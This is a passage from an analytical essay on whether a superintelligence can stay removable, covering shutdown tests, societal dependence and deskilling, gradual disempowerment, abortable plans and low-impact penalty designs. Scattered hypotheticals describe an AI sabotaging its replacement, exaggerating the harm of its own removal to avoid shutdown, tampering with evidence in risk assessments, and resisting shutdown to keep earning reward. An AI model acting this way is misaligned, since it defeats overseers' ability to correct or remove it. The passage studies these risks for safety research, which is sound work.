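Richens and colleagues show the problem with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but half of those killed by the second treatment, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it.

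Carey and Everitt assume that the utility function already includes any aversion to risk, for instance by averaging the logarithm of welfare, which gives more weight to losses at low levels of welfare. This barely helps in the example of the unlucky tenth. The logarithmic average is the same as if everyone had a welfare of about 100.3, so removal still passes. Richens and colleagues count harms and benefits separately and let the user give extra weight to harm. Their method gives removal an average benefit of 18 and an average harm of 8, so removal fails if a point of harm counts for more than 2.25 points of benefit.

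Caution also averages over circumstances, including those in which nobody would want to remove the AI. Suppose removal would leave people at 120 in nine cases out of ten, but at 10 in the tenth, because the AI has sabotaged its replacement. The average is 109, which passes the test, but people most need to remove the AI in the tenth case. A safer rule would apply the test separately to each kind of failure that might make people ask for shutdown.

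### Passing at every moment

Carey and Everitt model a single decision and treat a longer deployment as a series of them, each with its own shutdown problem. An AI that passes on its first day may therefore fail later. If welfare after removal starts at 110 and falls by two points a year as people lose their skills, it drops below 100 after five years, even if the AI hasn't changed.

The danger of a shutdown can also vary from minute to minute. Perez points out that abruptly stopping a process plant, such as a chemical works, can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. Carey and Everitt similarly say that an AI running an electricity network should ideally end its influence on the world and responsibly return control to the user.

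If the test required an instant stop to be harmless at every moment, it would rule out surgery by an AI, since stopping halfway could kill the patient. Allowing time for a handover solves this, but people then depend on the AI while they are trying to remove it. An hour-long handover may be harmless if the AI is obsolete, but not if it is hostile.

### Estimating a world nobody has tried

Once people have adopted an AI, they can't observe the world without it unless they remove it, so they can't check the effects of removal beforehand. Richens and colleagues explain that outcome statistics alone can't show what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment, and that a model of cause and effect is needed. Drug trials can at least compare groups of patients, but there is no second human society to use as a control group for a superintelligence.

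"The world without the AI" could mean welfare on the day people adopted the AI, or what welfare would be by now if they had never adopted it. If welfare started at 100 and would have grown by 2% a year without the AI, it would have reached 149 after twenty years. Removing the AI at that point and leaving welfare at 110 would make people better off than when they adopted it, but much worse off than if they never had.

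In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, then restored access in stages by 1 July. Fable 5 had been public for only three days before the withdrawal, and according to Perez, Anthropic argued that other public models had comparable abilities. The episode gives some evidence about the effects of removing an AI, but little about removing one that people have relied on for years and can't replace.

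Carey and Everitt acknowledge a deeper difficulty, which is that caution refers to the human's true utility function. If designers knew that function, they could build an AI to maximise it and would have much less need for shutdown instructions. Nayebi likewise objects that relying on an explicit human utility baseline limits practical use. Regulators would have to use rough measures instead, such as health, income and access to essential services. They could use these to identify a disastrous removal, but could hardly settle a close case such as 110 against 100.

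Regulators might also rely on AI to make the estimate. Perez quotes Anthropic's safety policy, which warns that AI systems might come to do much of the analysis behind risk assessments while being highly capable of deceiving people and obscuring evidence. The policy's remedy is a very high standard of evidence, which Perez considers a poor answer to a system that can tamper with the evidence. An AI that wanted to avoid shutdown could exaggerate the harm its removal would cause, and one that wanted permission to expand could understate that harm.

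## How benefits create dependence and permanent change

Critics of a removability requirement argue that almost any benefit large enough to transform a society makes its source impossible to remove. Their case rests largely on dependence, which is how much worse off people would be if they gave up a system than if they kept it. In the opening example, a society gained 50 points from an AI but stood to lose 90 by removing it once people's old skills had lapsed. The extra 40 points of loss came from the society's own adjustments to the AI. Societies tend to make such adjustments in four steps, and they have gone through all four with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser.

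### How fertiliser became a necessity

Crops need nitrogen. Until the early twentieth century, farmers got it from manure, from plants such as beans that capture it from the air, and from deposits of guano and nitrate. The Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air, then supplied far more. At first, farmers could have gone back to the old methods and lost only the gains from the new one.

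Next, people lose the ability to use the old methods. Mines close, grain farms stop keeping animals, and young farmers don't learn the crop rotations their grandparents used. Giving up the new method would now leave people worse off than before they adopted it.

The society then grows to fit its new capacity. Our World in Data's *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026) estimates that the share of people who rely on this fertiliser for food rose from zero in 1900 to 44% in 2000 and 48% in 2008, and assumes no change since. It also cites another estimate of 3.8 billion people in 2019. These figures don't predict how many would starve without the fertiliser, because people could eat less meat, waste less food and plough more land. But the world could no longer manage without it, as it did in 1900.

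Finally, withdrawal becomes politically impossible. Sri Lanka tried to withdraw chemical fertiliser on 6 May 2021, when the government banned all imports of it overnight. The government gave health and environmental reasons, but its most pressing motive was to save the $400 million a year spent on imports. Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes (2023), in *Fertilizer Import Bans, Agricultural Exports, and Welfare*, found that fertiliser imports fell by more than 99% within four months. Rice yields fell by 32%, although farmers planted as much land as before. *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* concluded that organic fertiliser could not have filled the gap in any scenario it examined. In November, about six months after imposing the ban, the government lifted it in the face of social upheaval.

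Ghose and colleagues estimate the average welfare loss at 1.5% of income, and at 4% to 8% for farmers. The average is low partly because Sri Lankans could import rice and some workers could move into other industries, and partly because farmers in the economic model lose about half their fertiliser, a milder shock than the ban at its peak. If the whole world gave up fertiliser at once, nobody could import the missing food. Sri Lanka was already short of foreign currency, and its government could not sustain even a partial and temporary loss of fertiliser.

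### Whether people lose their skills

An AI can replace human judgement, so the decay of skills may matter more than it did with fertiliser. The most discussed measurement of this decay comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of nineteen experienced doctors at several Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight suspicious growths. When the doctors worked without AI, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards.

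Because the study had no control group, Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the result as a signal that needs testing. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, report further criticisms: patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Two other measures, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly.

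A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested how doctors perform once AI is taken away. It followed thirteen doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and recorded how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
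|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate changed significantly from the first period to the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI, which would reconcile this finding with the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it.

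The trial is less reassuring about AI that helps a great deal. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they had little reason to rely on it. The less experienced doctors did gain, but they were also improving with practice, which could have hidden a loss of unaided skill, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period. A separate three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that unaided detection did not decline, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this a reassuring signal. But practice over those three years could have hidden a loss there too.

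Experiments outside medicine can isolate the effect of AI better, but they are very short. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, randomly assigned people to solve fractions with or without an AI assistant, then took the assistant away without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems and the others solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded people who did badly early on, and AI could have helped weak participants avoid exclusion. In a second experiment, which screened everyone before the AI appeared, people who had used AI solved 71% and the others solved 77%. AI users who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference between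 those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups.

These sessions lasted about fifteen minutes, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such trials do not establish a lasting loss of skill. The evidence from older technologies is mixed. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' skills. They also cite research in which pilots who used automation kept their manual skills but got worse at diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. People would need those diagnostic and decision-making skills when an AI fails.

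All the doctors in the Norwegian trial had performed at least a hundred colonoscopies before it began. A doctor who trained before AI arrived has a skill to recover, but one who has only worked with AI may never have learned it. If a superintelligence ran a service for thirty years, most of the people asked to take over would never have done the work without it.

### What outages reveal

Outages show briefly what removal would be like. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed at the same time, which *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called unusual. *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (Monitor, 2026), a Slovenian account, reports that Claude's problems lasted just under three hours and ChatGPT's a little over two, and that, surprisingly, the world didn't stop. But most people can put off three hours of work until the evening, so the outage is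 weak evidence of how they would cope with a longer removal.

Disruptions to AI services seem to be getting more common. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports figures from Ookla, a company that tracks online services, on days when an AI service drew more than ten times its usual number of problem reports. Four services in the United States had a total of 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Ookla used the median for the whole period as the usual number, so a service that was gaining users would cross the threshold more easily towards the end.

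Software that other machines need to run can do more damage. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under eighty minutes, but people had to repair many computers by hand, and airlines cancelled flights for days. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

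We can learn more about people's habits from longer interruptions. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten frequent users in South Korea gave up language models for four working days and kept diaries. They put off tasks, accepted lower standards in their writing and underestimated how long work would take. One student said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Several also felt the work was more their own. The researchers chose people who relied heavily on AI, and four days is too short to relearn much.

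A much larger group of programmers coped better when they lost access to ChatGPT. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 36,000 such users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Experienced developers were no less productive overall, though they were slightly slower at simple tasks such as debugging. Less experienced developers produced more and better work. The tool they lost was far weaker than today's coding agents, so the result fits the critics' argument, which predicts that people can easily give up an AI while it contributes little.

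### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could lose power as well as skill. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. States need workers to tax and soldiers to defend them, and companies need staff. If AI does the work and the thinking, that need shrinks, and so does the pressure to look after people's interests. People may still vote and spend money, but these powers count for less when people have little else to bargain with.

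The losses can reinforce one another. Companies that run on AI can use their wealth to push for laws that favour more AI, while AI-made news and entertainment change what voters ask for. Each decision to hand more work to AI can be sensible for whoever makes it, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that together these decisions could cause an effectively irreversible loss of human influence.

Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from companies that run on one superintelligence. The law still lets ministers switch it off, and the AI would comply. But the government would immediately lose most of the money for pensions, hospitals and police, and the companies would lobby hard against the shutdown. Voters who wanted the AI gone could no longer put pressure on the government by threatening to strike, because nobody would need their labour.

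The argument probably gives too much weight to whether people are needed. Democracies pay pensions to people who no longer work, partly because those people vote. States that live off oil revenue are a closer comparison because their rulers need less from citizens, and many of these states are undemocratic. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and kept them afterwards. This suggests that institutions people build before an AI becomes indispensable may last after it does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise holds that delegation alone does not permanently disempower people, because they may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

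### A point of no return

If human capacity declines gradually, it may reach a point where normal institutional processes can no longer restore it. Sahoo (2026) calls this point the reversibility threshold in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. A government can still hire and train people to take back a task before the threshold is crossed, but afterward rebuilding would take so much money for so long that no institution would choose it over continuing to use the AI.

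Sahoo models capacity, C, as shrinking each year:

C next year = C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09U)

D is the share of decisions people have delegated to AI, and U is 1 if their remaining capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. If people delegate half their decisions and leave their remaining capacity unused, it falls by 13% a year and halves in about five years. In Sahoo's simulations, institutions reach the threshold in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest the AI's decisions.

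These dates come from assumed rates of decline, which Sahoo borrows mainly from research on outsourcing and forgetting. The equation also has no term for rebuilding, so capacity can fall or stay level but never recover. The simulation therefore can't test the claim that recovery becomes impossible, which rests on Sahoo's argument about money. Sahoo leaves open where the threshold would lie for a real society.

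Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, do include relearning. They write human capability as H, between 0 and 1, and delegation as D:

change in H = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, which requires practice and is faster when people already have some skill. The second is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. In a separate equation, delegation grows when the AI is more capable than the people, and when others are delegating too. If nobody delegates, a society that has lost all its skill relearns about 25 times more slowly than one that has kept half.

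In their simulations, they measure the AI's capability as a fraction of an expert's. Human capability stays above 0.80 while the AI's is below 0.80, but drops to 0.16 when the AI's reaches 0.90. In the model, a superintelligence always makes further delegation attractive because it is at least as capable as any human, so D keeps rising unless something outside the model, such as a law, limits it.

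The evidence behind the model is thin. Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate from a single result in each of four fields, including the disputed Polish study, and acknowledge that this leaves no other data to test the fit. They also matched the model to school mathematics scores in fifteen countries, with internet use as a proxy for delegation, but scores can fall for many reasons. The near-impossibility of recovery depends largely on the value of 0.01, which they chose. Schools routinely turn complete beginners into competent adults, as long as teachers and textbooks survive. The model is most plausible for skills that people learn from other practitioners, such as running a power grid in an emergency, where the last experts may retire before anyone notices they have no successors.

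### Depending on a technology while controlling it

People can depend on a service and still control it. Billions of people would suffer if they lost electricity or clean water, yet governments regulate the suppliers, replace bad managers and shut individual plants for repair. Tested fallbacks also reduce the harm from an interruption, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out. A hospital depends on the grid, but its generator lets engineers shut off mains power without killing patients.

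People have even removed technologies that whole industries relied on. Cars once ran on leaded petrol, and refrigerators used gases that damaged the ozone layer. Governments phased out both, and people went on driving and keeping food cold because engineers found substitutes before the bans took full effect. Sri Lanka banned fertiliser without a substitute and had to abandon the ban. So people can remove a technology that does an essential job if something else can do that job.

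This works best when the supply is divided. Fertiliser, for example, comes from many plants, and a cracked pipe in one does not damage the others. Suppose a society gains 80 points from ten AIs that different companies built independently. If it removes one, it loses about 8 points, and the other nine can probably take over some of the work. But if the ten are copies of a single model, a serious fault in one is likely to be in all of them, and people would then have to remove all ten at once and lose at least 80 points.

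Ordinary infrastructure also has no influence over whether people replace it, but a superintelligence could be the government's best adviser on how to do without one. The examples of electricity and petrol therefore show that a society can keep control of what it depends on, as long as enough people outside the system understand it and can judge the alternatives.

### Benefits that outlast the AI

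The fertiliser example also shows that people can keep a transformative benefit after its inventor is gone. Humanity can't easily give up the Haber-Bosch process, but the process stayed in use after Fritz Haber died in 1934 and Carl Bosch in 1940. If an AI had invented it, people could have switched off the AI the next day and kept the fertiliser. The critics' claim that a transformative benefit makes its source irremovable fails to distinguish the inventor of a process from the factories that run it.

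A durable benefit outlasts the AI that produced it, whereas an ongoing service stops when the AI stops. Many benefits are a mixture.

| Benefit | What people keep | What they lose with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical proof | The proof | Nothing |
| A vaccine | The design and the factories | New versions, if the virus changes |
| A new crop | The seed | Replacements, as pests adapt |
| AI-written software | The code | Repairs, if nobody else understands it |
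| Running a power grid | Equipment and records | The balancing of supply and demand |

Whether people keep a benefit after removing the AI depends on their own abilities as well as on the AI's work. A reactor design, for example, remains useful if human engineers can build and run the reactor. If only the AI can keep the reactor stable, people are relying on an ongoing service, even though it looks like an invention.

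In the opening example, before any skills lapsed, removing the AI took away 40 of the 50 points the society had gained. If the AI had worked on proofs, drugs and materials instead of running services, the society might have lost only 10.

A steady supply of discoveries is an ongoing service, since it stops when the AI is removed. People who expect a new cure every year will resist losing next year's. But their health won't fall below its current level unless old cures stop working, as antibiotics do when bacteria become resistant. Giving up a hoped-for improvement is generally easier to bear than a blackout, so a superintelligence used mainly for research could be both transformative and removable. Nobody knows how much of a superintelligence's potential value would come from research.

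### Stopping an AI and undoing its work

Benefits that remain after an AI is shut down don't make people dependent on it, but its mistakes can remain too. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Abortable plans*, gives the example of an AI told to paint a car pink. The AI builds microscopic machines that copy themselves and paint the car. If the owner presses a shutdown button halfway through, the AI stops, but the machines may keep copying themselves and painting.

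An abort button would do more, because the AI would design the machines from the start so that a single instruction makes all of them and their copies quietly destroy themselves. A plan is abortable if people can call it off at any point with little lasting effect. The half-finished work and the steps for ending it must together leave the world almost unchanged, so the AI needs to prepare those steps before it begins. This also requires a workable measure of how much the world has changed, which is the central difficulty for low-impact AI.

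Many ordinary plans have such an exit. A doctor can try a short-acting drug before a long-acting one, and a city can close a street with barriers before it digs up the road. Other plans reach a point after which they have no exit. For example, once an AI has published the design of a dangerous virus, it can't make people forget the design.

Keeping a change reversible can also undermine its benefit. In the earlier malaria example, the AI could design its insects to need a chemical that people supply, so that people could remove them by withholding it. But if the insects died out before they had eliminated malaria, the disease could return. Somebody would therefore have to supply the chemical every season to maintain a benefit that would otherwise have lasted on its own.

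An exit can also become unusable. Suppose the microscopic machines purify a city's water and the city lets its old treatment plant fall into disrepair. Pressing the abort button in the first week would return the city to its former state, but pressing it ten years later would cut off the city's clean water. The machines would be as easy to destroy as before, but the city would have come to depend on them. An abortable plan therefore remains abortable only while people can still live without its results, which is close to what the caution condition requires of shutdown.

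### Which permanent changes matter

If a removability requirement forbade every permanent effect, it would forbid curing a disease. Economists have a more discriminating way to judge permanent effects. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a natural area when the development would be irreversible and its benefits were uncertain. Waiting has a value that an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out, because people may learn something while they can still act on it. Claude Henry showed in the same year that decision-makers who replace uncertain results with their average choose irreversible options too readily. Both results hold even if people don't dislike risk.

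Suppose an AI proposes a permanent change to the climate, with a 60% chance of a benefit of 100 and a 40% chance of a harm of 80. A year's study would reveal which, but the delay would mean a loss of 10. Engineers might also find a reversible version. If it went wrong, trying it and then undoing it would mean a total loss of 15.

| Choice | If the change is good | If it is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
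| Make the permanent change now | 100 | −80 | 28 |
| Study it for a year, then decide | 90 | −10 | 50 |
| Make the reversible version now | 100 | −15 | 54 |

Waiting a year is worth 22 more than making the permanent change now, although the change looks worth making on its average alone. Waiting would remain the better choice unless people lost 32 or more by the delay, and here they lose 10. The reversible version is slightly better than waiting, because people can learn from it while they enjoy it. If a year's study would teach them nothing, they should not wait, since they would face the same gamble a year later and have lost 10.

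Delay can have irreversible effects too. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, and a government that postpones a cure out of caution cannot undo the deaths that occur while it waits. Under this argument, people should consider what each choice, including waiting, would prevent them from doing later, rather than favor inaction in general.

By this measure, curing a disease is very different from losing the ability to govern, though both may be permanent. Eradicating smallpox took away almost nothing that anyone wanted to do, and the people it saved could go on to make their own choices. If a society forgets how to run its courts or public finances without AI, it loses the means to correct other mistakes, including relying on the AI. Such a permanent loss should count heavily against a deployment even if the deployment's average effect looks good, because the average includes outcomes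 that people could otherwise have reversed.

Counting options is too crude, though. A treaty that permanently bans a weapon removes a choice, and most people would be glad to lose it. People also disagree about which choices are worth keeping, and a superintelligence that advised them could influence their views.

Some changes give individuals more choices but leave society with fewer. Fertiliser let billions of people live and eat well, but society can no longer go back to farming without it. An AI that cured many fatal diseases could have a similar effect if the population then grew too large to feed without AI-run farms. The cures would last without the AI, but the farms would need it to keep running, so switching it off would become harder as the cures saved more people.

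## Whether the requirement leaves only a very low-impact AI

An abortable plan requires a measure of how much an AI has changed the world. Researchers have looked for such a measure mainly to build a low-impact AI, which loses points for changing the world beyond its task. Critics argue that people can remove only an AI that has changed very little. If so, a removability requirement would leave people with roughly this low-impact AI. Its usefulness would depend on how its designers measure impact and how heavily they penalise it.

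### A penalty for changing the world

Many goals are harmless in a weak AI and dangerous in a strong one. A weak AI with the goal of filtering spam sorts messages, but a superintelligence could stop spam by shutting down the internet. Designers could list everything it must not do, but the list would have to grow with the AI's abilities. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed penalising large changes of every kind instead. Their AI maximises:

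U = u − μR

Here u measures how well the AI does its task, R measures its impact, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. Because u has an upper limit but R does not, doing the task better can't offset the penalty for an enormous impact.

R compares the actual world with one in which nobody managed to switch the AI on. To give that second world a real probability, the designers could send the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then estimates what the future would look like in each case.

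The two futures always differ in some way, because every action moves some atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest describing the world by millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. An AI that took over the world would disturb many of them. Because R compares probabilities, it does not count accidents that the AI could not have foreseen, such as making a breakfast that changes one voter's mood and swings a very close election.

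### The tuning problem

The obvious way to choose μ is to start so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI may go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. The following invented numbers show how this could happen.

| Plan | Task score u | Impact R | U at μ = 0.10 | U at μ = 0.06 | U at μ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
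| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful plan | 0.5 | 10 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Drastic plan | 1 | 15 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

At a weight of 0.10 the AI does nothing, and at 0.06 it carries out the drastic plan. The careful plan is not the best choice at any weight, because the drastic plan achieves more per unit of impact.

If the drastic plan had an impact of 100 instead of 15, the careful plan would be best for any μ between about 0.006 and 0.05. The designers would still have to find that range without stepping over it. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a million small reductions in μ that change nothing, then one that skips the safe range. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that any fixed step size can skip it.

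Designers can widen the range by choosing a task that a careful plan can almost complete. If the careful plan in the table scored 0.95 instead of 0.5, it would be best for any μ between 0.01 and 0.095, even though the drastic plan's impact is only 15. This approach suits modest tasks, such as making a few more paperclips, better than the ambitious tasks people might want a superintelligence to do.

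A more basic difficulty is that even a careful plan may have a large impact, because news that an AI has done anything at all could affect later AI research, economic policy and much else. Armstrong and Levinstein conclude that in many cases there may be no safe value of μ, because the AI must either do nothing or have a large impact. Lindner and colleagues expect AIs that predict the consequences of their actions in more detail to tend more strongly towards doing nothing. A superintelligence would foresee more consequences than any other system, so it might be the hardest kind of AI to make useful in this way.

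### Letting some effects through

Armstrong and Levinstein looked for ways to permit the effects people want while penalising the rest. One way is to exempt the AI's output from the penalty. Suppose the AI may send a single message. A second device produces random messages when the AI is off, so any message the AI might send could also have appeared by chance. R then compares the world in which the AI wrote the message with a world in which the random device happened to produce the same one. R therefore leaves out the effects of the message but still penalises anything else the AI does, such as copying itself to other computers.

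This exemption fails if the message itself is dangerous. An AI could send the design of a machine that does far more than its readers realise, and the penalty would not apply to the result. The exemption limits the risk to the message, which people must then judge for themselves, as they must with an AI that only answers questions.

A variant exempts a result instead of a message. The AI recommends one of a thousand shares, and a year later the AI's owners announce whether that share beat all the others. A random pick would succeed one time in a thousand, so R compares the world in which the AI's advice worked with the world in which a lucky guess worked. The AI can make its owners rich but can't have much other impact. The method only works for results that could plausibly have happened without the AI. A random pick could turn out to be the best of a thousand shares, but random text would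 practically never contain a cure for cancer.

Their cleverest scheme uses two AIs. In the example, people want to use a laser to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. A single low-impact AI would not help, because saving the Earth is a very large change. So people build two AIs, and ask Alice for the laser's horizontal coordinate and Bob for the vertical one. Alice's goal concerns only worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses whatever Alice does, so giving the correct coordinate completes Alice's task with almost no impact. Bob's goal likewise concerns only worlds in which Alice is off. In fact both AIs are on, so both coordinates are right and the laser hits the asteroid. Neither AI has a reason to add something harmful, because that would count as an impact even with the other AI off.

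The scheme works only while each AI is unaware that the other is running. If Alice and Bob were robots that could see each other, each would have to plan as if the other were off while seeing that it was on, and nobody knows what they would do. Armstrong and Levinstein considered having each AI learn a general concept of low impact from the worlds in which the other is off. But the rule "nothing happens if Bob is off, and a nuclear war starts if Bob is on" would also count as low impact, because Bob is off in all the worlds Alice learns from. They found no easy way to exclude such rules.

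People also have to divide the task into parts that are harmless on their own, which requires knowing in advance what the parts will do together. Astronomers know what a well-aimed laser does to an asteroid, but people may not know how to divide the work if they want a superintelligence to discover something that nobody understands yet.

Two AIs can also hide their impact by accident if each would take over the whole job when the other failed. Arbital's *Low impact* explains that each AI can then calculate that the outcome would be almost the same if it did nothing, so it rates its own impact as close to zero, however much the two achieve together.

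### Curing cancer and keeping the death rate the same

Yudkowsky's example, also from Arbital, is an AI whose task is to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so a cure would greatly lower the death rate. The AI cures cancer, then causes enough other deaths to keep the death rate where it would have been. It has completed its task and reduced its impact, but people wanted a cure so that fewer people would die.

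The designers could exempt everything that follows from completing the task. The AI would then have no reason to offset the fall in deaths, but it would also face no penalty if its cure replicated itself and consumed the living world. Both the fall in deaths and the destruction would be consequences of the cure, and people would accept only the first. To tell the AI which consequences to exempt, the designers would have to tell it what people value, which penalising impact was meant to make unnecessary.

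Arbital considers a neutral rule that would exempt a consequence from the limit on impact only if most ways of doing the task would share it. The rule would exempt the lower death rate from a cure for cancer, because almost any cure would have that effect, but it would not exempt consuming the biosphere, because very few cures would do that. If the task were to shut down a nuclear power station, the rule would exempt the amount of radioactivity released in a typical shutdown, even though people would want the AI to release less.

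The same problem occurs in ordinary engineering. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't help, because the AI either shuts the plant or risks releasing the poison. To avoid both outcomes, someone has to specify that poison is worse than oxygen.

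Impact penalties can still be useful, because designers might need to exempt only a short list of consequences, such as people living longer and hospitals losing income, and could penalise everything else. Writing that list for one cure is much easier than describing everything people care about. But the list needs to be complete, because the AI would have a reason to cancel any benefit its designers forgot to include.

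### Measuring lost options

Later researchers measured impact by what an AI makes impossible. A simple version rewards the AI for being able to return to its starting point. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) points out that this fails whenever the task itself is irreversible. For example, an AI making an omelette has to break eggs. It then can't return to its starting point, so the reward gives it no reason to avoid further damage, such as setting fire to the kitchen.

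Relative reachability, which Krakovna and others proposed in 2019, distinguishes large losses from small ones. It considers every state the world could be in and asks how many steps the AI would need to get there. For a predictable world, the penalty is the average over all these states of:

max(0, γⁿ′ − γⁿ)

Here n is the number of steps needed to reach a given state from the present situation, n′ is the number if the AI had followed a default course, such as doing nothing, and γ is a number slightly below 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the AI could have put flowers in a vase in two steps. If it moves the vase one step further away, the penalty for that state is 0.81 − 0.73 = 0.08. If it breaks the vase, it can never reach that state, and the penalty is 0.81. Burning down the kitchen would make many more states unreachable, so the total penalty would be much larger.

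The comparison with a default course also prevents meddling. An AI that only tried to keep every option open would take sushi away from someone eating it. Relative reachability does not penalise the AI for letting the person eat, because they would have eaten the sushi even if the AI had done nothing.

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the reward for taking action a in situation s as:

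R(s, a) − (λ/N) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Here R is the ordinary reward for the task, not an impact measure. The N extra goals may be unrelated to the task, and Qᵢ is how well the AI could achieve the i-th of them after the action. The weight λ has the same role as μ. The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses, so an AI that seized a data centre would be penalized for becoming better at pursuing other goals. The hope is that an action that barely affects many arbitrary goals will also barely affect the ones people care about but forgot to mention.

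Both methods need a default course, and the cancer problem comes back when designers choose one. Lindner and colleagues discuss an AI that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the default is doing nothing from the start, the AI may collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken anyway. Designers can prevent this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. But then an AI that opens a door on its way to the shops has no reason to close it, even if wind through the open door will knock over a vase inside. Krakovna and colleagues suggested keeping the first default and rewarding the AI for as long as the task stays complete. Lindner and colleagues object that this would give the AI a new incentive to prevent shutdown, since it would keep earning rewards after finishing the task.

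### What the penalty cost in SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested their method in SafeLife, a set of games based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned points for building grey patterns or removing red cells. The grid also held green patterns that did not affect the score, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed them. They used only one extra goal, which a neural network generated from random exploration, and they did not tell the agent that green cells mattered.

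| Task | Reward, compared with an agent without the penalty | Side effects, compared with the same agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, many green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

The penalty reduced side effects on every task and lowered the reward on only one. This was a considerable advance in 2020, since earlier tests had used grids with a few dozen possible states, while SafeLife has billions. But the reduction was smaller in a second set of runs on the first task, where the agent with the penalty caused just over half as many side effects as the ordinary agent and earned 98% as much reward.

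SafeLife also showed that a penalty can be weighted too heavily. When the researchers raised the penalty's weight to five times its usual value, the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving entirely. They could search for a good weight safely because the worst an agent could do was disturb some green cells.

The higher rewards are probably weak evidence of how a superintelligence would perform. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty helped their agents learn, and accept that an agent that already played perfectly might have to give up some reward to avoid side effects. A superintelligence would be much more like that agent than like a small network partway through training.

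### Adjusting the penalty during use

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, found a way to set the weight automatically. Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, score each action the main AI might take. The penalty is how far their scores differ from the scores they give to a cautious default action. People choose an acceptable rate of violations, α, and after each step the system changes the weight:

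new λ = old λ + η(loss − α)

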